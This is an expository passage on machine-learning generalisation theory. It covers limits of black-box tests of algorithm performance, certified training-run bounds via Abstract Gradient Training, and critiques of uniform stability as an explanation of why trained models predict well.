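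Evaluating one fitted model is much easier, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average loss on held-out examples. It is harder to evaluate the algorithm, meaning its performance over all the training samples it might have received. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) proves that black-box tests of this performance are also limited, and finds that assuming stability does not remove the limit.

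### Certifying a training run

Someone who can inspect the training procedure can do more than a black-box tester. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks an interval for every weight throughout training. The intervals contain the weights that training would produce if any k examples in the observed sample were replaced. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a guaranteed range for its loss.

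This yields a bound ε(S) on the effect of one replacement, starting from the observed sample S. The mean gap depends on all samples, however, and ε could be much larger on others. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore use the quantity

B(S) = sup ε(S*)·e^(−b·d(S, S*)), over all samples S* of size n

where d counts the examples in which S and S* differ, and b > 0 is fixed in advance. Replacing one example changes log B by at most b, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to log B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed sample,

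E G(S) ≤ B(S_obs)·exp(b·√(n·log(1/δ)/2) + nb²/8)

For b = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9. The weight in B then decreases slowly as samples differ more from the observed one. At n = 500, a sample that differs in 22 examples still has a weight of about 0.37, so the certificate has to hold for samples well away from the observed data.

The experiments are small. Most use 500 training examples and a network with one hidden layer of 16 units:

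- The image tasks are telling odd from even digits in MNIST, and animals from other objects in ImageNet. For ImageNet, the certified network is only a classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18.
- The text task is detecting hate speech, with a small classifier on top of frozen language models such as Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
- Computing bounds for 100 values of k took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds for models trained for 100 steps.

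Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds. Another method, which estimates its constants numerically, repeatedly gave values below the true gap, which are not valid bounds. Their own bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because the intervals widen at every layer.

The training settings also keep the weights close to their starting point. With gradients clipped at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, no weight in the language-model comparison can move by more than 0.5 in 100 steps. Certifying the language model's pretraining would be a far larger task.

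The guarantee covers the mean gap over training samples, not the gap of a particular trained model. A version for a particular model multiplies the largest certified difference in loss between any two training sets by 1 + √(2n·log(1/δ)), which is about 56 at n = 500 and δ = 0.05. That bound is useful only if the algorithm barely responds to its data. The main experiments also use 500 to 1,000 validation examples, which could be used to bound the trained model's risk directly. The certificate is more useful for questions about the algorithm, which are hard to answer with black-box tests.

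### Which hypotheses does stability favour?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland object in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the definition of stability does not favour any kind of hypothesis. In the ridge rule, for example, replacing the penalty (λ/2)·‖h‖² with (λ/2)·‖h − h_0‖², for an arbitrary vector h_0, biases the rule towards hypotheses near h_0, but the stability proof still holds with the same β. Starting SGD at h_0 instead of 0 also leaves its stability bound unchanged.

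The choice of h_0 affects the slack. If the best hypothesis is far from h_0, a stable rule fits the training data badly, and stability guarantees only that it will do about as badly on new data. Some preference among hypotheses, such as for those near h_0, is unavoidable, because among all functions that agree with the training labels, equally many give each possible label at any unseen input. The data alone therefore give no reason to favour one prediction over another. The paper proposes preferring short computer programs that have access to everything already known.

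A stability bound does not need to predict a low training loss, because the training loss can be measured directly. Hardt and colleagues argue that if SGD fits the data in a reasonable number of steps, it must generalise. For example, suppose the labels in the logistic run with β ≤ 0.1 were fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs. Every weight vector would then have expected risk at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the mean training loss could not be below 0.59. If the run typically reaches 0.05 on real labels, the inputs must carry information about the labels in a form that SGD can pick up quickly from its starting point. Stability theory does not explain why real data have that form.

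The reply works for short runs on convex losses, but less well for deep networks, many of which can fit arbitrary labels, as Zhao notes. If a training procedure fits coin-flip labels perfectly, its mean gap on them is ½ under the 0–1 loss, so its β is at least ½. Since β does not depend on the distribution, the same value applies when the procedure trains on real labels. Uniform stability therefore cannot explain why the procedure does well on real labels. Stability under one distribution can be small for real labels and large for random ones. But for an interpolating network, leave-one-out stability is the mean expected risk, so proving that it is small is no easier than proving directly that the network predicts well.
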